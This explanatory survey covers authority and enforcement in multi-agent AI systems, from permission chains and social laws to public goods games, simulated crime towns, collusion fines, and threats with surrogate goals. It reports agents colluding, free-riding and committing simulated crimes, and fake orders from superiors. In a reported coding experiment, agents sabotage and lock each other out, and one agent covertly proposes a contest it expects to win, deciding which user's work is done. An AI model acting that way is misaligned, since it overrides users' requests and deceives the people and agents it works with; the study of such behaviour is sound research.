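A worker may need to open files, send messages or spend money on the user's behalf. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a rule for how much authority the worker receives along with the task: it may do only what every party in the chain, from the user down to the worker itself, may do. If *P*₀ is the set of the user's permissions, *P*₁ the manager's and so on, an agent at step *k* has the authority

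*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₖ

where the symbol ∩ means keeping only what the sets have in common.

| | Read | Write | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worker acting for the manager and user | Yes | No | No |

In this example, the worker is only allowed to read when it acts for the manager. The user and the worker both have permission to pay, but the manager does not, so it cannot pass that permission on. Adding another agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add them, and the task stops if none are left. In the theory of Carabelea and colleagues, power requires permission as well as skill, so the worker has the power to pay when it acts for itself but not when it acts for this manager.

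Several people may have a say in approving an action before the chain begins. The designer then has to state whether all of them must agree, as with a purchase that needs the finance department's consent, or whether one approval is enough, as when any senior doctor can authorise an emergency exception. Besanson requires everyone to agree by default.

The rule fails if the payment service checks only the worker's login. The worker has permission to pay, so the payment goes through even though the manager that ordered it lacks that permission. The service has to check the authority of the whole chain. Besanson also describes "constraint laundering", in which an agent that is not allowed to do something passes the job to another agent without that restriction. To prevent this, workers inherit the manager's restrictions, and the manager's software checks any restrictions that a worker lacks the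 information to apply.

Under this protection, a manager cannot use a specialist payment worker unless the manager is also allowed to make payments. This gives designers a reason to grant managers every permission their workers might need, which could let a faulty manager do more harm. Besanson tested the wider framework on a simulated purchasing task, where it let through no forbidden actions as long as its checks were exact. The simulation relied on controlled assumptions and doesn't show how well the framework would work in a real company.

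### Orders that a worker can ignore

Permissions limit what a worker can do, but cannot make it do what the manager asks. A worker cannot pay, whatever its instructions, if the software gives it no payment tool or rejects its payments. But if the manager tells a worker with an email tool not to contact a supplier, the worker still can, and only the model's tendency to follow instructions prevents it. Besanson argues that prompts cannot enforce limits, because a model may ignore or reinterpret them, or get around them through its tools.

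The managed teams that Kim and colleagues tested combined authority that was enforced with authority that the workers merely respected. The software controlled who could send messages to whom, while how closely the workers followed the manager's instructions depended on the models. Schulz-Schaeffer had observed that an agent programmed to follow a rule cannot break it, but a language model trained to follow instructions can disobey them. Enforced authority is power in the strict sense because it withholds something the worker needs in order to act, whereas an order that the worker merely respects is closer to influence.

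Models can also be too deferential. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, May 2026) tested six models on 14 pairs of roles of different rank, such as school principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In one test, one character tried to change the other's mind. In another, one character asked the other for something that a model should refuse to provide. The table shows how often each attempt succeeded, by the rank of the character who made it.

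| Model | Persuasion, low rank | Persuasion, high rank | Harmful request, low rank | Harmful request, high rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

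Higher rank helped in every case, but only by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Within model families, the larger models generally showed a smaller gap. Rank affected style less consistently. People of lower status tend to adapt their way of speaking to their superiors, but there was no statistically significant sign that low-ranking characters did this more than high-ranking ones. In four of the six models, high-ranking characters said "we" more and "I" less, as people of higher status do.

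Deference to rank may explain only part of the gaps in the table. The speaker's and listener's ranks changed together, so we cannot tell whether high rank made speakers more persuasive or low rank made listeners more compliant. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and human reviewers agreed with it only about four times in five.

Vijjini and colleagues then told the models not to show these effects. With GPT-5, persuasion fell below 2% for both ranks, so the gap between them almost disappeared. A worker with that instruction might also ignore good advice from its manager. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B changed much less. Vijjini and colleagues leave open whether developers can separate such effects from the rest of what a model has learned.

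They did not test false claims of rank, but their results suggest that a worker might give extra weight to any text that appears to come from a superior, such as a fake order from the manager on a web page. Besanson's framework labels outside information with its source, so the software can block a high-stakes action based on untrusted text even if the worker treats the order as real.

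## Rules and punishment in simulated agent societies

A manager can give orders only to its own workers, but a rule can apply to every agent in a place, even when the agents have different owners. In *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992) called such rules social laws and looked for ways to design good ones.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) mentions a plan to fill a new building at Stanford University with about 100 mobile robots, which different members of the department would program. One person could take charge of all the robots, but would have to revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, the robots could negotiate each time two met, which might leave them little time for anything else. If every robot kept to the right of its path, none would meet head-on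 and they would have nothing to negotiate.

### How much a law should forbid

Formally, a social law is a set of pairs, each made up of an action and a condition under which agents must not take it. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law makes other agents easier to predict but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its goals. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent robots from colliding but also from reaching their destinations.

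Researchers compared several traffic laws for robots on a square grid. Under the simplest, all the robots follow one winding circuit through every square. They never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach the square behind it. A second law adds one-way lanes, priority at junctions and a fixed route inside each block. If the grid has few robots for its size, a trip that would take a lone robot 100 steps takes about 300 under this law. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method finds one quickly in every large case, but the designer has to find it only once.

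The second traffic law lets robots choose where to go and in what order, but not whether to obey it. Schulz-Schaeffer reported that many researchers objected to that loss of choice. Boella, Grossi and van der Torre (2008) quote a 2005 definition that reserves the term "normative multi-agent system" for systems whose agents can decide whether to follow the norms. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* puts laws that a designer imposes in advance on the lowest of five levels of development. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe agents that weigh a norm against the sanction for breaking it, and break it if that serves their goals better overall.

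Shoham and Tennenholtz asked what would happen if some agents disobeyed. Tennenholtz (1998) later studied stable social laws, which no agent has a rational reason to break. A law to keep to the right is stable, because a robot that switches to the left risks a crash. A law that tells agents to pay for something they could have for free is not stable unless breaking it would leave them worse off.

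### Prevention and deterrence

A designer can implement a rule by prevention, which makes the forbidden action impossible, or by deterrence, which leaves it possible but punishes it. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre call these regimentation and enforcement in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. Payment software that rejects a worker who lacks permission is an example of prevention, and it works whatever the worker wants.

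Deterrence works only through the agent's own decision. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, state the condition as

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *S* is the loss it causes and Δπ is the gain from breaking the rule. As with robot A's threat in the warehouse aisle, the smaller the penalty, the more certain it has to be. Prevention needs no such calculation, but the designer must be able to recognise the forbidden action before it takes effect. That is easy for a payment and hard for a lie.

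### The public goods game

Economists often study punishment with the public goods game, a social dilemma for several players. Each of *N* players receives *e* tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, which is greater than 1 but less than *N*, and divides it equally. Player *i*, who contributes *c*ᵢ, earns

πᵢ = (*e* − *c*ᵢ) + α(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)/*N*

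where *c*ₙ is the last player's contribution. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, uses a version with four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, so each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. Suppose one player contributes 12 tokens and the others contribute 10, 14 and 8. The pot holds 44, and the first player earns 8 + 0.4 × 44 = 25.6. It would have earned 20 + 0.4 × 32 = 32.8 by contributing nothing. Yet if nobody contributes, everyone earns 20, and if everybody contributes everything, everyone earns 32.

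Many experiments add a second stage, in which a player can pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The player who withheld 12 tokens gained 7.2, so a punishment of 9, which costs the punisher 3, would have made that unprofitable. If the free rider then contributed 12 in the next round, the punisher would gain 4.8, but so would the other two players, who paid nothing. Each player therefore prefers to leave the punishing to someone else, and in the last round nobody can recover the cost. Economists call this a second-order dilemma. If nobody will pay to punish, the threat of punishment won't deter free riders.

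### Models that can join a group with sanctions

People often overcome both dilemmas. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), players chose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. By the final rounds, 93% were choosing the group with sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of seven language-model agents over 15 rounds. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the receiver 1, while a punishment cost the giver 1 and took 3 from its target. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation. In this table, free riders are agents that contributed 5 or fewer of 20 tokens.

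| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
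| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All five contributed less than the four ordinary models, and most of them often avoided the group with sanctions. In its explanations, o1-mini argued that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

The study's title overstates these results. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode. Its contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, and all the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

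It is also unclear whether sanctions produced the cooperation. GPT-4o hardly ever punished, and GPT-4o mini contributed more than DeepSeek-V3 although it joined the group with sanctions far less often. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, while people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Each punishment destroys four tokens, while a reward only moves one token between agents. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards and earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

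Teo tested the effect of punishment more directly by running the game with and without it. The agents used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024. In earlier experiments with people, punishment had raised contributions in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. It lowered the agents' contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The agents had less room to improve than people did, since they gave between 8 and 15.6 tokens in the final round without punishment, but they could have given up to 20.

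In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, though the largest model punished low contributors more. Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received and what it dealt out in the next round, whereas human free riders sometimes take revenge on the cooperators who punished them. Teo's software counted unreadable replies as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded. The paper is a working draft, and its results for small, older models may not hold for current ones.

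### A town with four crimes

In 2026 the company Emergence AI built Emergence World, a simulated town in which language-model agents can work, vote, make laws, and assault or rob each other. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that Emergence AI ran the same town five times for up to 15 simulated days, changing only the models. The ten agents running on Grok were violent and all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents also all died, but with little violence, while the Gemini agents were violent and survived. Most of the agents that died seem to have run out of energy rather than been killed in attacks. The town had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect.

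Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town as CoordX World to test what enforcement would change. They work at CoordX, whose protocol records every action as a signed entry in a shared log and can block an action before it takes effect. Two of them designed the protocol, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses before each study, reported every run and published their data. The four studies comprised 79 runs, and each run had ten agents using one Grok model for two or three simulated days. The agents had 39 tools, four of which were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson.

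The first study compared the town without enforcement to a version that blocked all four crimes. Blocking stopped 87 attempts and no crimes occurred, while runs without enforcement averaged 12 crimes each. Signing every action without enforcing anything made no clear difference. In another version, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching.

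In the second study, an agent that intimidated or punched another gained 80 points on a score that raised its wages, and lost points if a report against it was proven. When proof depended on witnesses, the software accepted a report with a probability based on police figures from New South Wales, such as 48.6% for intimidation. When proof came from the signed record, the software accepted every accurate report. The table gives totals for five runs of each version.

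| Enforcement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, committed most of the crimes in every study. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when there was punishment, while Anchor's total rose from 152 to about 250. Totals also varied widely between runs with the same rules. Among the runs that used proof from the record, one had 2 crimes and another had 123.

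Victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime, so few did. The third study let them report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%. There were fewer crimes with the record in four of five pairs of runs, and the total was 118, compared with 154 with witnesses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute this reduction to agents other than Anchor, but their figures show that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107. The study cannot separate the effect of better proof from the effect of the prompt, which told the agents that "a reported crime is always proven".

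Individual punishments had little visible effect on Anchor, which received 54 of the 57. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Eight punishments were not followed by another crime, but seven of those came in the last two hours, when the agent had little time left to offend. Offenders also made 32 attacks on agents that had reported them, which makes reporting riskier and worsens the second-order dilemma.

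Prevention avoids that problem because it needs no reports. It also worked better than punishment in a simulated marketplace of 18 agents that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite. But they did not measure how much prevention hampers honest agents, and their software cannot detect lies or threats in permitted messages.

### When the referee cheats

Someone has to run the software that blocks crimes. In the fourth study, the ten agents belonged to three organisations. Anchor's organisation hosted the town, blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged reports. Another version had no host. Each organisation checked every action, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own approved it. Neither version had any crimes while everyone was honest.

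Hyland-Wood and colleagues then programmed the host organisation, Anchor, to let its own agents' crimes through, delete them from the log and file false reports against other agents. Anchor's agents committed 71 crimes over five runs. The host rejected all 42 complaints about these crimes and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, punishing innocent agents. Without a central host, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

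The rules of the two versions produced these outcomes, but they did not determine how the agents responded. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected victims to stop complaining or to strike back. Instead, the agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although no complaint had succeeded, and they hardly ever tried to retaliate. Nobody proposed expelling an agent of the organisation that cheated.

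The shared record may also allow one dishonest organisation to block legal actions, if every other organisation must approve an action. The study did not test this, and its simulated agents had no way to attack the protocol itself.

### Escalating penalties for collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues punished simulated firms for colluding, an offence that cannot be detected from any single action. In their market, two firms run by language models each make two products and choose how much to produce. The price of each product falls as total output rises. The firms can raise their profits by dividing the market, with each mostly leaving one product to the other.

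The governance graph is a public diagram of a firm's possible legal standings and the moves between them. A firm starts in good standing and can move to a warning, then a fine, then suspension from the market. The fine is 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. Good conduct earns credits that reduce later fines, and a firm can return to good standing from every penalty.

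An ordinary program, without a language model, checks for signs of collusion. One sign is concentration, which it measures for each product by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. An even split between two firms gives 0.5, a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.68 and a monopoly gives 1. Firms cannot have their fines reduced while the figure is above 0.65.

If collusion raises a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,200 a round, the lowest fine would be $420 and the highest $1,200. Under the deterrence condition, the firm has reason to stop colluding if it expects at least a 48% chance of paying the lowest fine, or at least a 17% chance of paying the highest.

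Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and pairs of these models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with a written ban in the prompt and 5.6% with a governance graph. The graph reduced average collusion for all six combinations of models. The written ban was unreliable, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

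The firms received 427 fines and 303 warnings but only 12 suspensions. Since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty, the firms mostly changed their behavior after breaking the rules rather than obeying from the start.

The program that imposed the fines and the researchers who measured collusion both relied on concentration and specialisation, so firms may have learned to avoid those signs while colluding in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that firms could exploit fixed thresholds, and want to test the system with more than two firms and with firms that can talk to each other. A dishonest operator could also misuse the system, though outsiders could check the public rules and permanent log.

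### Why punishment might fail on language models

Punishment worked on the simulated firms but not on Anchor, perhaps because Anchor was punished too rarely. It lost 210 points for each proven report, but victims reported only a third of crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore put the expected penalty for an intimidation at about 69 points, even with perfect proof, while the gain was 80. Victims would have had to report more than 38% of crimes before obeying scored better, or 78% with proof from witnesses. Even an agent that calculated perfectly would have kept offending, so the study does not show that enough punishment would fail.

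Anchor's instructions are another possible explanation. The firms' task was to make money, which fines took away. Anchor's task was to create conflict, and in its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a setback. In the second study, runs without rewards for crime had fewer crimes in three pairs and more in the other three, which also suggests that Anchor was not offending for gain. Rerunning the simulation with a different profile for Anchor but the same punishments would test this explanation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call for studies with more than one offending profile, other models and longer runs.

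Teo's explanation is that a model settles on a way to play when it recognises the type of game and doesn't revise it between rounds. When Teo told the largest Qwen model what the others would contribute, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do. Over ten rounds, however, contributions stayed flat or rose for models of every size, while people's fell. Teo's explanation could account for why punishment had no benefit in this game, but it doesn't fit the results for the firms, which did change their behaviour.

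The firms received a notice every round with their current standing, the penalties they faced and how to recover. Models may respond more to a clear description of a punishment in the prompt than to the loss itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite the simulation *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions when they perceived the punishment as more severe. If descriptions matter most, the notices might have worked without any fines, at least until the firms noticed that they weren't losing money. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report a comparison of notices with and without fines, and their written ban, which threatened no automatic penalty, had little effect.

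Agents may also be poor at punishing each other, even if they respond to punishment. Agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* preferred to give rewards, several of Teo's models punished the most generous players, and victims in CoordX World didn't report most crimes. The governance graph avoids this problem because a program imposes the fines, so no firm has to pay to punish another.

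## Force and threats: coding agents with conflicting instructions

In the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated, firms could not switch off the program that fined them. Agents without such a program or a manager above them have to stop each other themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which three such agents received conflicting instructions.

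In each run, the three agents were copies of one Claude model, each with its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). All three had to rewrite the same Python program on a fourth machine, one in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model. They based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real use.

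### From sabotage to truce

Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code. A run could end in four ways:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one agent gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed on how to end the conflict
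- without a settlement, when time ran out

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Some of those truces began with force. In several runs with the two Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. A Mythos Preview agent that considered a lockout called it "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

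An agent that locks out another exercises power over it without having authority over it. The lockout withholds access that the other agent needs, as payment software does when it rejects a worker's payment, but the limit is imposed by a rival rather than a designer. A lockout is not a threat, because it leaves the other agent nothing to decide. A threat includes a demand, such as "stop, or I will lock you out", and the attacks that Anthropic describes included none.

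### What the truces settled

Agents often made peace after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. The notes were a form of influence because they changed what the agents believed about one another. The truce that followed was an exchange, in which each agent stopped attacking because the others did too.

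In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents chose a winner themselves by holding a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. In one run, the Rust agent proposed the tournament because Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it called the plan "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that favored it. Rust won, and the other two agents stood down.

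Power, exchange and influence all contributed to this result. The agents exchanged promises to accept defeat, and the Rust agent used influence when it presented a contest it expected to win as a neutral test. Each agent also had the power to keep the others from finishing, which determined what they could expect if they failed to agree.

If an agent values completing its own version at 1 and an endless fight at 0, even a 5% chance of winning a biased tournament is better than fighting on. The losers might therefore have accepted the tournament even if they had noticed the bias. An agent that expected to win the fight one time in three would have had reason to refuse the tournament. Once the tournament was over, a loser that cared only about its own version would have gained by breaking its promise and attacking again. The losers kept their promise, which suggests that something besides their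 original task guided them, perhaps a trained tendency to keep agreements.

The users of the two losing agents did not get the work they asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that the agents should not have had the authority to decide which user's request to fulfil. In some truces, the agents asked for a human and so left that decision to people.

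### A conflict that the researchers arranged

The researchers caused the conflict by giving the agents incompatible instructions, and gave each agent administrator rights that let it lock out the others. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so we cannot infer from the 98% figure how often agents outside the laboratory would fight or make peace. Each run also used three copies of the same model, and a Mythos 5 agent that restores a rival's access might do badly against a model that never makes truces.

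Tighter permissions would have prevented the lockouts, and a manager that chose one language at the start would have prevented the conflict. But calling an agent a manager may not be enough. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a game. A prompt that named one of them chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it made little difference. According to the commentary, this was because the chief executive could not cancel work or control budgets.

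Anthropic's researchers want future work to create environments that put agents under the kind of social pressure that shaped human cooperation, and to redesign online institutions for participants that can copy and improve themselves.

### When a threat is credible

If one coding agent had told another to stop or be locked out, the second agent would have had to judge whether the first would carry out its threat. Jesse Clifton (2020) analyses this kind of decision with a simple game in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. A threatener makes a demand of a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out its threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If nobody makes a threat, both get 0.

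If the threatener loses nothing by backing down, it has the same commitment problem as robot A in the warehouse aisle. The target therefore refuses, and the threatener has no reason to make the threat. Game theorists call this outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan remains its best choice at every later stage of the game.

Clifton describes several ways a threat can become credible anyway. An agent that meets others repeatedly can build a record of carrying out its threats. It can also remove its own option to back down, or make backing down worse for itself. It may also tend to retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off. People show this tendency in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other often rejects an unfair split, leaving both with nothing. Agents might acquire similar habits by training with other agents.

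### Why giving in invites more threats

Suppose the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat, and the target gives in with probability *g*. The threatener can expect

5*g* − 2(1 − *g*) = 7*g* − 2

so the threat pays if *g* is above 2/7, or about 29%. A target that fully believes a threat loses less by giving in, 5 instead of 10, but others who hear of it will raise their estimates of *g*. The threatener also gains resources that it can use to make further threats.

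The target loses 5 more by refusing than by giving in this time. Refusing still leaves it better off overall if that deters more than one later demand of the same size that it would otherwise have given in to. Refusing only deters potential threateners who learn of it, and they may not if agents can change their names or conceal their records.

An agent could go further and commit itself never to give in. That would remove the motive for threatening it, if everyone knew about the commitment and believed it. But if a threatener has already committed to carrying out its threat, or wrongly expects the target to yield, the target suffers the full loss of 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes a similar danger, in which two AI systems each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done. Their demands total 120%, and neither can back down.

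### A harmless target for threats

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2017) proposes a way to limit the damage from threats. An agent adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it cares about as much as the thing it wants to protect, but whose failure harms nobody. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill someone, and nobody would be harmed if the threat were carried out.

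In Clifton's numerical example, the target changes the game by handing its decisions to an agent with a surrogate goal, which the threatener can attack slightly more easily than the target's real goal.

| Outcome | Real result for the target | Result as its agent counts it | Result for the threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| Agent refuses, and the threatener attacks the real goal | −10 | −10 | −2 |
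| Agent refuses, and the threatener attacks the surrogate goal | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

If the agent gives in 60% of the time, the target loses an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 from a threat against the real goal, but only 3 from a threat against the surrogate goal. The threatener's average gain rises slightly, from 2.2 to 2.24, so it has reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead. Threats become only slightly more attractive overall, since the threatener now gains on average when the agent gives in more than 27.5% of the time, instead of 28.6%.

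A surrogate goal does not stop extortion, because the target still loses 5 whenever its agent gives in. It also works only if the agent takes the harmless threats against the surrogate goal seriously. If the agent gave in to them 10% of the time, the threatener would lose 1.21 on average by making them, and would go back to threatening the real goal.

### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reports an attempt to make language models respond equally to both kinds of threat. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, mostly about threats to a person or business. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost.

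They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses
- a three-step procedure that detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one and asked the model to respond to that
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

In the three-step procedure, the model handled each step without access to the others. It therefore chose its response without the information that the original threat was harmless. That information might have made it less likely to give in.

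Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely. The three-step procedure did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, which the researchers measured in 1,216 situations where an agent could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. It changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the simple prompt without step-by-step reasoning.

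These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model often refused to translate threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable results for 55 of its 101 scenarios. The models' ordinary responses also depended heavily on the prompt. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to get more varied responses and discourage giving in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

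The threats were also fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless target. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also note that it is not always clear what an equal response would be. A business can answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one, but there is no obvious equal response to someone burning money.

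### Reducing the cost of conflict without inviting more

A threatener will switch to threatening the surrogate goal only if it believes the target has that goal. The target might be pretending, and even if it has adopted the goal, it has reason to hide this so that nobody threatens the goal. Baumann suggests that AI systems might solve this problem by letting others inspect or simulate them, or by having the surrogate goal from the start. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as another obstacle, since both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the threatener.

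Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies these improvements for people who delegate decisions to representatives. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve, and both do badly if both dare. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin for the win.

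The players can instead agree on what each combination of choices will lead to, then write down their choices in secret. In this example, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede freely, but can commit to it in return for a payment. If the first player writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of colliding and a 7/12 chance of both swerving.

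| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Neither player does worse in any row, and they need not agree on who would have won. The coding agents' tournament could leave an agent worse off, because one that would have won the fight could lose the tournament.

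The agreement works only if both players can bind themselves to it. The prospect of a less harmful conflict may also tempt them to demand more before they agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this temptation as an open problem, because an agent may refuse to join if it expects the other side to raise its demands. The center also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

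## Task markets: agents that bid for work

A manager agent can divide a task well only if it knows what its workers can do. In a task market, the workers supply that information by bidding for jobs. Most task markets pay the winner, which makes them a form of exchange.

### Announcement, bid, award and report

The best-known early design did without payment. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out the messages that computers in a network could use to share out work. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, presented the design as a kind of negotiation. Smith's example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic:

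1. Announcement: computer 25 can process signals but has no sensors. It tells the whole network what job it has and where it is. It also states who may bid (computers with sensors in its area), what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Bid: each computer with sensors compares the announcements it has received, and bids to the nearest manager just before the deadline. Computer 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors.
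3. Award: computer 25 picks bidders that together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It gives computer 42 a contract for two of its three sensors.
4. Report: computer 42 gathers the data and sends back the results, which computer 25 processes.

Any computer can be the manager of one job and a contractor on another. A contractor can split its job and announce the parts, so a hierarchy forms without anyone designing it. The bids in this example contain no prices. Smith assumed the computers would cooperate, so the protocol has no defence against a computer that exaggerates what it can do.

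### Prices that adjust

In 1993, Wellman, in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, proposed solving planning problems by building an artificial economy and letting it find its own prices. The agents are consumers, which buy the goods they like best among those they can afford, and producers, which maximise profit. In the simplest version, an auctioneer announces a price, the agents reply with the amounts they want, and the auctioneer changes the price in proportion to the shortage or surplus:

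new price = old price + α × (demand − supply)

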